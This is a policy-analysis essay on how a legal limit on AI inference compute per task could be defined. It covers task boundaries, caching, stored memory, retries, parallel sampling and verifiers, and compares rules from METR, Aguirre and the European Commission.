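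METR has a more useful definition of a task as a coherent, self-contained piece of work that nobody can easily split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

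Under this distinction, the example job could be one task or several with the same four subagents. If they search separate parts of the program independently, each search is a separate task. If each search depends on what the previous one found, the whole attempt is one task.

Human time is also hard to measure. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time.

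METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These include designing new tests for AI, which METR's staff then judge. METR acknowledges the difficulty of measurement in the title of its announcement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

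AISI compared how long people take to complete a task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed at it, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. This minimum was higher for longer tasks. On AISI's fitted curve, a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens.

AISI's rounded examples don't fit that curve. AISI says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on week-long work. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so at the steep end of the curve it would need 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which comes to millions or tens of millions, not billions. The general finding that longer tasks need more tokens looks sound, but a drafter should not use these figures to convert hours into a limit.

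The finding raises a problem for any fixed cap. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, written in February 2026, separates two reasons for rising inference costs. Models are taking on larger tasks, and they may also be using more computation relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. Ord is mainly concerned with extra computation on a given task. A cap on total FLOP restricts both, so it would stop a long but routine repair before it stopped an unusually intensive effort on a short problem. A limit on FLOP per hour of human work would separate them, but it would depend on estimates of human time, which evaluators find hard to make.

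### Budgets and results in money

Some evaluators measure spending instead of tokens. In a July 2026 note on ways to score agents, METR (2026) argues that spending should ideally include all costs, such as running experiments, as well as the model's own inference. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model and let them spend up to $10,000, The Decoder reported.

ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of puzzle tests, publishes the cost per task alongside scores on its public leaderboard. That cost includes all the samples behind an answer. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 at two settings. With 6 samples per task, the model used about 330,000 tokens on each puzzle and scored 75.7%. With 1,024 samples, it used about 57 million tokens on each puzzle and scored 87.5%. Both settings used about 55,000 tokens per sample, so a limit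 on each sample would have treated them alike.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, led by researchers at Princeton, records the cost of running an agent on a benchmark. For its 2025 paper, the team made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or just under $2 a run. Settings that made models reason more, and so use more computation, lowered accuracy in most comparisons. The leaderboard's cost figures did not account for discounts on cached tokens, so they would overstate what a customer with caching pays.

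Money is a weak basis for a compute limit because prices vary. The blog essay *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* gives an estimate of $12,500 for one attempt at AISI's network attack, calculated by multiplying 100 million tokens by the output price of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. AISI priced runs of the same length on two other Anthropic models at about $85. The models have different prices, but much of the gap is probably because most tokens in a long run are repeated input, which is far cheaper than output. A dollar limit would also allow more computation every time a provider cut its prices.

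### Energy per prompt

Energy studies usually report a figure per prompt. *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. This figure includes the energy used by the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and overheads such as cooling. It excludes training, the user's device and the network outside the data centre.

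When the researchers counted only the active AI chips, the figure fell to 0.10 watt-hours. The broader measurement is 2.4 times higher. Supporting processors and memory account for about a quarter of it, and idle machines for about a tenth.

A limit in FLOP avoids most of this dispute, because idle machines and cooling systems do no arithmetic for the model. Where the task begins and ends matters much more. In the example, each call after the first processes 2,000 fresh tokens and the whole project processes about 16 million, so measuring the project instead of one of those calls raises the token count by a factor of about 8,000.

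The median also gives little information about agents. Google's researchers chose it because a small share of prompts, some with very high token counts, use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort the average. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user, but long agent jobs belong to that small share. Suppose 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one agent job uses 240. The median is still 0.24 watt-hours, although the agent job accounts for 91% of the energy.

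### The functional unit

Environmental auditors have a general method for this problem in life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. The auditor first chooses a functional unit, a measured amount of what the product does, and uses it as the basis for every comparison. For paint, the functional unit might be protecting ten square metres of wall for 20 years. A comparison per litre would favour a paint that does less harm per litre but needs reapplying twice as often.

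Tokens and model calls measure what goes into the work, as litres of paint do. A functional unit for the example job would be one repaired fault. A model that uses less computation per call could still use more per repair if it needed more calls.

Evaluators already have a measure of this kind. Irregular proposes cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Unlike cost per attempt, it accounts for failures. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so if one run in five succeeded, each success would cost $50. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, cost per success first falls as the budget grows, then rises as agents spend more on runs that make no progress.

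Cost per success wouldn't work as a legal limit on its own. While an agent is running, nobody knows whether it will succeed, and a job that never succeeds has no cost per success. A limit has to apply to computation as it happens, including computation that turns out to be wasted.

Life-cycle assessment also has to deal with processes that serve several products. Under the international standards, auditors should split such a process into separate parts where they can and divide its effects among the products only where they can't. The same problem arises when an agent's search of a company's files helps with two repairs. A counting rule would have to assign the search to one repair, divide it between them or count it in full for both.

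### From a test to a rule

An evaluator writes the instructions, sets up the computer, decides what counts as success and fixes the budget before the agent starts. In ordinary use, the user makes most of these decisions and may change them along the way. The company in the example might ask for one repair, look at the result and then ask the agent to rewrite the surrounding code, so nobody could have specified at the start where the task would end.

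A regulator can't use rules that end an attempt when the model reaches the correct answer, because most real jobs have no answer key. The regulator can rely only on events that appear in the records, such as a final response, a long pause or an exhausted budget.

The accounting rules transfer more easily to a legal definition. McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators should state their choices about budgets and repeated answers as part of the measurement. A legal definition should likewise state whether the limit covers one attempt or all of them, whether repeated text counts each time, and whether checking models are included.

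It should also specify whether the limit applies to every task or to an average across tasks. METR distinguishes a fixed budget for each task from an average budget that an agent can distribute according to difficulty. Under an average, a company with 10,000 small jobs could save most of its allowance for one very large job, the kind of use that worries Ord.

METR's test for a single task could help an auditor determine afterwards whether the work in one session depended on the results of another. The ten-session project would count as ten tasks if each repair stood alone, but as one if each repair uncovered the next fault. The company couldn't change the count by splitting its instructions into smaller pieces. But work that divides easily would receive a new allowance for every part, and this includes some dangerous work, such as searching thousands of programs for a single weakness.

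## Where the count starts: earlier computation, cached context and stored memory

Evaluators start each attempt from a clean state, but an agent in ordinary use rarely starts from one. Before the agent receives its first instruction, a developer has trained its model, the provider may have processed the company's documents, and an earlier run may have left notes, each of which takes computation. A counting rule that ignores this earlier computation lets users avoid the limit by doing the hard work in advance. If the rule counts all of it, training alone exceeds any sensible limit on a single task.

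### Aguirre's definition

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues for hard limits on AI computation, gives the fullest published definition. Its appendixes contain the technical details.

The starting point is the compute causal graph, which contains every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed a given output of an AI model, such as an answer. This covers the model's inference, its training, the preparation of the training data and any computation that produced the text the model read. Under the cautious reading in the appendix, an earlier computation that could physically have affected the output counts unless there is a clear reason to think it didn't.

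Some inputs may themselves be AI outputs, so the same rule applies to each of them in turn. Suppose an agent reads a bug report that a second model wrote from a third model's summary of the logs. The graph of the agent's answer then includes the inference and training of all three models. The recursion stops at any input that a human has significantly changed. If an engineer had largely rewritten the bug report, the graph would exclude the two models behind it.

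Aguirre defines three quantities from the graph:

- Training Compute is all the computation in the graph of a model. If a model learned from a larger model's outputs, this includes the larger model's training.
- Output Compute is all the computation in the graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every model involved.
- Inference Compute Rate is the change in Output Compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between them. For one model working steadily, it is roughly the speed of the computers running it.

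### Taking training back out

Aguirre proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation that goes into any output, so the limit counts training. If the developer of the example model used about 20 tokens of data per parameter, training took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. One agent loop adds 2.18 × 10^16 FLOP, or about two hundred-millionths of that. The company would have to run about 46 billion loops, all feeding into one output, to reach the limit.

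For almost any real job, then, a cap on Output Compute is in effect a cap on training. Aguirre seems content with this, since the sample plan in the appendixes describes the same 10^27 FLOP as a limit on training.

A per-task limit can use the subtraction in the rate definition. Training and the first 49 calls are part of the Output Compute of both the 49th response and the 50th, so subtracting the former from the latter leaves only the computation used to produce the 50th response. A drafter can do the same for a whole task by taking the graph of the final result and removing everything that already existed when the root instruction arrived. Aguirre doesn't propose such a limit, but does want companies to report the marginal energy and cost of each output, which relies on a similar subtraction.

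The subtraction works only when each output builds on the last. Suppose the model finishes the example loop and then answers a short question from someone else. Less computation went into the second output than the first, so the change in Output Compute is negative. The appendix also describes the rate as the computation used to produce the next output divided by the interval. A drafter should use that version because it can't fall below zero. The drafter must also decide what counts as one output, which could be a token, a response or a repaired program.

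### When a user types "continue"

The appendix gives no test for a "significant" human change, but the word has to refer to the change's content rather than its causal effect. Suppose the agent stops after one loop and the user types "continue". The agent would have done nothing more without that message, but the message adds almost nothing to the roughly 109,000 tokens of text the agent carries on from, most of which it wrote itself or collected with its tools. If "continue" were a significant change, anyone could reset the count with one word, as users already can with Anthropic's task budgets.

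The content a person adds is also hard to measure. Word count is simple but unreliable, because a user could paste in a long, irrelevant document, or settle the direction of the whole job with one word by picking one of three plans.

A better test is whether the message sets a goal that the root instruction didn't cover. "Now write a sales brochure for the program" sets a new goal, but "continue" doesn't. Picking a plan is less clear, but it probably belongs to the same task, because the agent produced all three plans to meet the original goal. Somebody has to read the messages to apply this test, which worsens the privacy problem that Ansari sees in monitoring individual calls.

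The definition also leaves open how much of the history a human change removes. If an engineer rewrites one page of a 20-page design written by AI, the other 19 pages are still the model's work. Cutting off the history of only the rewritten page would be sensible, but few companies record who wrote each page.

### What a cache stores

Earlier computation also matters within a single loop, where providers reuse stored results for cached tokens. They keep these results in a key-value cache.

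For each token, a model computes two lists of numbers in each layer, called the key and the value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the key to calculate how relevant the earlier token is to them, and the value contains the information it passes on to them. This process is called attention. A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that point, so they stay the same when more text is added at the end. The provider can therefore store them and process only the new text in the next call.

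According to OpenAI's documentation, the beginning of the new request must match the stored text exactly. If the software changes a word near the start, the model has to process everything after it again.

Without caching, the model would process all 3 million tokens in the example loop instead of only the 109,000 fresh ones. This would increase the loop's compute by a factor of 27.5, from 2.18 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 FLOP.

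In practice, coding agents rely heavily on caching. *TraceLab* (2026) examined about 4,300 sessions by 43 developers and found that 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. The median call had about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. *TokTier* (2026) reports a similar figure, 94.2%, for a public set of runs by autonomous agents.

The number of fresh tokens therefore tracks the computation done. Total tokens track how much text the model has in its context, added up over all its calls. For a call with TraceLab's median values, the total is about 110 times the number of fresh tokens. A limit on total tokens would mostly penalise agents for long conversations.

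### The cost that remains

Cached tokens are not quite free, because each new token still has to consult the earlier ones. *UNREAL* (2026), a paper on long documents, gives the cost of each such pairing as 4Ld FLOP. Here L is the number of layers with full attention, and d is the width of the model, meaning the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. In each layer, comparing the new token with an earlier key takes 2d FLOP, and collecting the earlier value takes another 2d. For a model with N active parameters and t earlier tokens, the cost of one token is then roughly:

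FLOP per token = 2N + 4Ldt

The first term is the usual estimate of 2 FLOP per parameter. The second grows with the length of the context. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that the two terms are equal in a conventional model when the context length is eight times the model's width. For a width of about 8,000, that is around 64,000 tokens.

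The example loop ends at 109,000 tokens, so the second term matters. The table assumes the example model has a conventional design and a width of 8,192.

| | Tokens processed | Parameter term (FLOP) | Context term (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With caching | 109,000 | 2.18 × 10^16 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 4.0 × 10^16 |
| Without caching | 3,000,000 | 6.0 × 10^17 | 3.4 × 10^17 | 9.4 × 10^17 |

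Caching still cuts the loop's computation by a factor of more than 23, but the context term nearly doubles the cached loop's total. Under a cap of 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the cached loop would comply only if the legal formula left out this term.

A limit could include the context term by counting cached tokens at a reduced weight. In the example, a cached token adds about 3% as much computation to a call as a fresh token does. No single percentage would suit all models, because some newer designs have a much smaller context term, and *UNREAL* notes that layers using linear attention instead of standard attention have none.

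The Chinese company DeepSeek has reduced the term sharply. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the V4-Pro model needs only 27% as many FLOP per token as V3.2 at a context of a million tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the compute needed to generate a token by only a quarter.

V4.1-Flash also uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, so even uncached tokens require different amounts of compute. If the example model likewise used half its parameters for reading, the loop's parameter term would fall by 27%.

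DeepSeek's comparisons also give less weight to operations on less precise numbers. For V4.1-Flash, a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one. This weighting is reasonable for comparing the resources models use, but a legal definition needs to state whether it is allowed. A drafter could require providers to publish each model's FLOP per token at several context lengths, using a standard method, and then apply those figures to fresh tokens.

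A limit on energy would treat cached text differently. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates the energy an 8-billion-parameter model would need for the median request from GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which has 68,000 tokens of context, 63,000 of them cached. Caching cuts the number of input tokens to process by about 93%, but the estimated energy by only 63%. The paper attributes most of the remaining energy to the cache itself, probably because the machines have to move a lot of stored data while doing little arithmetic.

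### When the cache expires

Stored keys and values take up a lot of memory, so providers eventually delete them. The textbook's example model, with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, needs 8 GiB of memory for a context of about 8,000 tokens, although many models need much less.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a default cache lifetime of five minutes, renewed with each use, and a one-hour option at a higher price. OpenAI's newer models have minimum lifetimes of 30 minutes or 12 hours. DeepSeek keeps the main part of V4.1-Flash's cache for at least 72 hours. It keeps another part for only minutes but can approximately rebuild it by processing a short stretch of recent text.

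Suppose the cache expires just before the example agent's 26th call, perhaps because a test took six minutes to run. The model must then reprocess 59,000 old tokens. This increases the parameter term by 1.18 × 10^16 FLOP, or 54%, although the job and its result are the same.

Such pauses are common. *TraceLab* found that most cache misses happened while the system waited for the user's next message. Cache misses made the models process 3.8 times as many input tokens as the new text alone required. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed 24 hours of activity from three deployed agents and found that sessions spent far more time idle than working.

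A drafter can either count all the computation done, including this repetition, or count each piece of text only once per task. Counting everything matches what a meter on the chips would record, which matters for proposals like Aguirre's that would enforce limits through security features in the hardware. But whether the same job exceeds the cap could then depend on how quickly the user replies.

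Counting each piece of text once avoids that problem, and Anthropic's task budgets already work this way. This rule is probably better for a limit meant to restrict what a model can achieve, because processing the same text again gives the model no new information. It would be a poor rule for a limit meant to control electricity use or demand for chips.

### What the records show

Providers already record much of the data needed to draft a limit. Ansari finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all report cached tokens and reasoning tokens separately, so an auditor can see how many of each were used. Reasoning tokens should count in full, like any other tokens the model writes.

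In Anthropic's records, the field for input tokens covers only the text after the last cached section, so an auditor has to add two other fields to get the full input. Anthropic's documentation also shows that the model's response to one request is added to the cache as new input in the next request. In the example loop, 49 of the 50 responses would therefore be counted twice, and the fields for newly processed and written tokens would add up to 158,000 instead of 109,000.

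Billing records may also differ from the computation performed. OpenAI warns that a request can qualify for the cached price without reusing the stored keys and values. OpenAI also counts cached tokens toward its per-minute usage limits, while Anthropic does not.

### One document, many users

Suppose a company loads a 100,000-token manual into the cache, and 1,000 employees then ask one question each. Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers fill the cache in advance with a request that returns no answer. On the example model, processing the manual takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP, leaving out the context term. Each question adds 1,000 new tokens, or 2 × 10^14 FLOP.

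A drafter could assign the computation for the manual to the first user, divide it among all the users, or count only the new computation each task does after its own instruction arrives. The table compares these rules with Aguirre's causal graph and leaves out training.

| Rule | First question (FLOP) | Each later question (FLOP) | Sum for 1,000 questions (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the first user | 2.02 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^17 |
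| Share the cost equally | 2.2 × 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^17 |
| Charge only fresh computation | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^14 | 2.0 × 10^17 |
| Aguirre's graph, without training | 2.02 × 10^16 | 2.02 × 10^16 | 2.02 × 10^19 |

Counting the earlier computation against the first user gives arbitrary results. Under a cap of 10^16 FLOP per task, the first employee to ask a question would exceed the cap, while the other 999 would comply with questions of the same size. The company could also send a meaningless question first, so that the earlier computation counts against that one.

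Dividing the cached computation among the queries that use it is fairer, but nobody knows how many there will be before the cache expires. The rule could work for an annual report, but not for deciding when to stop a task in progress. A company could also lower each query's share by sending thousands of trivial questions.

Aguirre's graph counts the full computation for processing the manual toward every answer. That makes sense for a limit on what goes into one output, but adding up the figures for all the answers overstates the computation actually done. In this example, the sum is about 90 times too high.

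Counting only fresh computation is the easiest rule to apply while a task is running, because the provider doesn't need to know about other users. The rule omits the computation used to process the manual, but for cached text the omission is limited by how much the model can read at once. If the example model could read a million tokens, the rule would miss at most 2 × 10^17 FLOP at a time, again leaving out the context term. That is slightly less than two attempts at the example job would use.

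If nobody loads the manual in advance, the model processes it when the first employee asks a question. That processing then counts as fresh computation for that employee, so the rule has the same flaw as charging the first user. A drafter could avoid this by giving shared documents a separate account, which the company would report as its own use. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep each organisation's cache separate, so one company's account would never include another's documents.

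### Computation before the question

Processing a document in advance saves only the computation needed to read it. A model can also reason about the document before anyone asks a question, and the rule on fresh computation would not count that reasoning either.

In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) studied computation done before a question arrives. They split mathematics problems into a background and a question. A model first received only the background, drew conclusions that might be useful and rewrote the text to include them. It then received the question with the rewritten text. On two sets of problems, the model needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy as without this preparation. Doing more computation in advance raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set and 18% on the other.

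When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by up to a factor of 2.5. Total FLOP could still rise, because Lin and colleagues assumed that a token costs ten times more when a user is waiting for the answer than a token processed in advance. A provider can do advance work slowly, when its machines are less busy.

Suppose a question normally takes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but only 200 after 5,000 tokens of preparation. If the user asks just one question, the total rises from 1,000 to 5,200 tokens, but a count that starts at the question falls to 200. If ten questions shared the preparation, the average would be 700 tokens per question.

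The method worked best when the question was easy to predict from the background text, and one of the reasoning models, OpenAI's o1, gained little from it. In one test, ordinary reasoning did slightly better when the model had a large budget after the question arrived. But someone trying to avoid a limit already knows the question, so the model doesn't have to predict it. They could describe the problem in the background text, let the model work on it overnight and ask the question in the morning.

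Advance work also has ordinary uses. *Context Recycling for Long-Horizon LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system that runs for about 39 minutes each night, updating business figures and repeating the previous day's 50 most common queries. It does this before anyone asks a question, and some of the results may never be used. If the drafter assigns the computation for each result to its first user or divides it among all its users, the computation for unused results goes uncounted.

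The nightly job does have a root instruction, the standing order that schedules it. A drafter could treat the job as a separate task and attribute its compute to whoever gave the order. That would work for the business figures, but it would give someone evading the limit two allowances, one for the night's work and another for the morning's question. So the definition would also need to count preparation for a particular task toward that task's limit, even if it takes place earlier.

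### Notes from earlier runs

Agents often save text for later runs, such as a summary of a long conversation or a memory file of notes. Suppose the example agent ends its first session, which took 3.27 × 10^17 FLOP, by saving 2,000 tokens of notes on the program's structure and the repairs it tried. Reading those notes at the start of the second session takes only 4 × 10^14 FLOP, about 800 times less.

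The later session may therefore benefit from far more computation than a count of its new tokens would show. The gap is larger than the one caching creates, because a provider can restore a lost cache by processing the same text again, while replacing the company's lost notes may require the agent to repeat the whole investigation.

No study seems to have measured how much computation a memory file can replace. The closest case is the study by Lin and colleagues, where the rewritten backgrounds cut later computation to about a fifth on fairly short problems. Notes from a long investigation might save much more, or very little if the earlier run went wrong.

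Under Aguirre's definition, the second session's total includes all the computation that led to the notes, unless a person has significantly changed them. This closes the loophole but soon counts too much. If an assistant updated its memory every day for a year, the total for a request to book a table would include the whole year's computation. If an agent read a web page that an unknown model had helped write, that model's computation might also count, and nobody could calculate the total.

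A narrower rule would count an earlier run in full if it served the same root instruction or prepared for the task being measured. General notes, published documents and the model's training would count only for the tokens needed to read them. If the company assigned the whole project at the start, all ten sessions would count together. If it gave ten separate instructions, notes about the program's general structure would add only the tokens needed to read them. But if the company ordered a session to work out most of the second repair in advance, that session would count toward the second repair.

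Enforcing this rule would require a record of where each memory file came from. Aguirre wants companies eventually to attach to every output a verified total of the computation used to produce it. A memory file could carry a similar total, along with the instruction that produced the file. Software could then add the earlier computation to the count when the same task continued. But the record would be easy to lose, because a user could copy the notes into a new file and present them as their own writing.

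## Counting retries and parallel samples

The company in the example makes three attempts at the repair and keeps only the last. One attempt by the five agents uses 545,000 fresh tokens, or 1.09 × 10^17 FLOP, and the three together use 1,635,000 fresh tokens, or 3.27 × 10^17 FLOP. A rule that counts only the kept attempt leaves out two thirds of this computation. The discarded attempts matter because trying many times and keeping the best result is one of the main ways to get better results from a model.

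### How systems try more than once

Some retries follow a technical fault. If the connection drops while the model is answering, the software sends the request again, and the model may do the same work twice. Other retries follow a failed check. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent that retries once with feedback if its first attempt fails, after which the system submits the better of the two attempts. In a chatbot, the user can check the answer and press "regenerate" to retry.

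Other systems make several attempts by design. In best-of-n selection, the model produces n complete answers and a checker picks one. In majority voting, the system returns the answer that the most samples agree on, so every sample helps decide the result. Tree search extends several partial solutions, scores them and abandons the weak ones, so most branches never become complete attempts.

Selection can also happen inside a single attempt. The system in *Mid-Harness* (2026) samples several candidate actions at each step, and a checker chooses the one the agent takes. TMAX-9B, a small model, solved 64.6% of a set of command-line tasks with four candidates per step and 68.0% with eight. The checker was OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of the result may come from the checker's knowledge. In the example loop, sampling four candidates at each of the 50 calls would raise the tokens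 written from 50,000 to 200,000 and the loop's total from 109,000 to 259,000, but the logs might still show one attempt.

Sometimes the user never sees the extra samples. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes TurboAgent, a program that sits between a coding agent and the model's provider. For each request from the agent, it samples several candidates from the model in parallel and returns the best one. The agent's records show one call, while the provider handles several. A provider can also do this inside its own service, and a remark in the forum post *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost* suggests that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro worked this way. When a provider does this, only the provider knows how many samples the model produced.

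### Rejected draft tokens

The smallest discarded attempts are single tokens. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one forward pass. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains that at the first rejection, the software discards that token and every draft token after it. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026) points out that the work of drafting and checking the discarded tokens adds nothing to the output.

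*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) gives a formula for the extra arithmetic. Let α be the probability that the main model accepts a draft token, γ the number of tokens drafted at a time, and c the draft model's computation per token as a fraction of the main model's. The number of operations then rises on average by a factor of:

(1 − α)(γc + γ + 1) / (1 − α^(γ+1))

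With five draft tokens, an 80% acceptance rate and a draft model that uses 5% as much computation per token, the factor is about 1.7. For the 50,000 tokens the model writes in the example loop, that adds about 7 × 10^15 FLOP, or 32% of the loop's total.

Speculative decoding makes the model faster without changing how likely it is to write any given text. Someone writing a compute limit can therefore treat rejected draft tokens like text reprocessed after a cache expires, leaving them out of a limit on capability but including them in a limit on energy or chip use.

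### What more attempts can achieve

Discarded attempts at a whole task are different, because each one is another chance of success. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at the example repair had a 30% chance of success, all three would fail with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. At least one would succeed 66% of the time, rising to 97% with ten attempts.

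The formula applies to one problem at a time. To score a model on a whole benchmark, *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calculates pass@k for each problem and then averages the results. Applying the formula to the model's average success rate instead can overstate the score. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its score stays at 50% however many attempts it gets, but the formula would predict 87.5% for three attempts.

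Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known results in *Large Language Monkeys*. They gave a DeepSeek model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one. Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000.

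These models are now obsolete, but Pistillo and Villalobos used data from the same paper when they proposed converting inference compute into training compute. On a coding benchmark, using 1,000 times more inference compute had the same effect as using more than 100 times more training compute. The extra inference compute was used to generate more samples, most of which a user would discard. If their count for each request left out discarded samples, it would omit the compute they want to convert.

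More recent work finds large gains that level off. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests on 12 long tasks, such as speeding up code for AI chips. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer rated its submissions. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is μ + σa, where a depends only on N and is about 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase therefore adds less than the one before. In the tests, 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain from 100 agents.

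When 100 agents were split into ten teams of ten, the best team beat the best of 100 agents working separately on 10 of the 12 tasks. On one task, turning a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best single agent scored 19.0.

Another of their results is evidence against capping each attempt. On a machine-learning task, doubling an agent's working time from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Running twice as many six-hour agents and keeping the best result worked better for the same total computation. A cap on each attempt would restrict longer runs, the less productive use of computation here, but not additional runs.

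### Picking the winner

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Brown and colleagues could check software repairs with tests, but they also tried mathematics problems without such a check. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of these problems with 100 samples per problem, and for 98.4% with 10,000. When the system chose an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, its accuracy rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

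A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers also limits the gain from extra tries. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that weaker models more often wrote faulty programs that passed a benchmark's basic tests. Some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o answer even with unlimited tries. When the researchers penalized wrong answers, the best number of tries was often below ten.

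A checker's mistakes matter most when success is rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of failures, 1,000 attempts will yield on average one correct result and about ten faulty ones that pass the check. A random choice among the accepted results would be right only about 9% of the time. Proof-checking software can avoid this in mathematics because it rejects invalid proofs.

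Checkers have improved since 2024 but still miss some of the gain available from repeated attempts. Kwok and colleagues used five attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at each command-line task in Terminal-Bench V2. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, the attempt chosen by the checker succeeded 86.5% of the time, and a perfect checker would have reached 92.1%. The checker gained 3.4 of a possible 9 percentage points.

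In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) got closer by using agents that inspect the finished work and run tests on it. On a newer version of the same benchmark, their system picked a successful attempt on 80 of 89 tasks, while a perfect checker would have picked one on 86. A checker that used the same model but only read the record of each attempt picked one on 74. The figure of 80 may be slightly too high, because the researchers gave credit when a successful attempt only tied for first place.

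Checking candidates also takes computation, so leaving the checker out of the count could hide a large part of the work. Choosing among 20 candidates by comparing every pair would take 190 comparisons. A shortcut from Kwok and colleagues would take 57 if it used two of the candidates as reference points. At their usual settings, the checker scores each pair 24 times, so even the shortcut takes 1,368 scorings.

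The value of extra attempts depends heavily on the checker, but a rule that counted them only when the checker is good would be hard to apply, because nobody knows how reliable a checker is on a new job. A user could also store the rejected attempts and search them again when a better checker became available.

### Two precedents from training

The rules for counting training compute already cover discarded work, though they differ on part of it. Under the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes computation used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model), unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the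 developer needed all 100 to find those ten.

The annex excludes computation that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as a failed experiment in generating synthetic data whose results the developer discards. The Commission's distinction thus depends on how the computation affected the model. The 90 rejected samples helped determine what the model learned from, while the failed experiment affected only what the researchers knew.

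In practice, it can be hard to distinguish a failed experiment from a batch of samples that could have been used. A developer might generate 100 samples, reject them all, change the instructions and generate 100 more. The first batch looks like a failed experiment, but the developer might have kept ten of those samples if the standard had been slightly lower.

Under the rules in Aguirre's Keep the Future Human, if a developer trains several models and discards some "on the basis of human judgment", the compute used for the discarded models doesn't count toward the total for the one that remains. Aguirre doesn't say what happens when a program makes the choice. The causal graph implies that the rejected models would then count, because a different result from any of them could have changed which one the program kept.

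The table extends Aguirre's rule from trained models to samples.

| Discarded work | Commission | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| A program rejects 90 of 100 samples | All 100 count | All 100 count |
| A person rejects 90 of 100 samples | All 100 count | Only the ten kept samples count |
| A person drops a failed experiment and learns from it | Does not count | Does not count |

The Commission's answer in the second row is the better model for inference. A person who picks one of 1,000 finished attempts supplies at most about ten bits of information, equivalent to ten yes-or-no answers, and the machine does the rest. Aguirre's exemption would also be easy to exploit, because a program could rank the 1,000 attempts and a person could then approve the top one.

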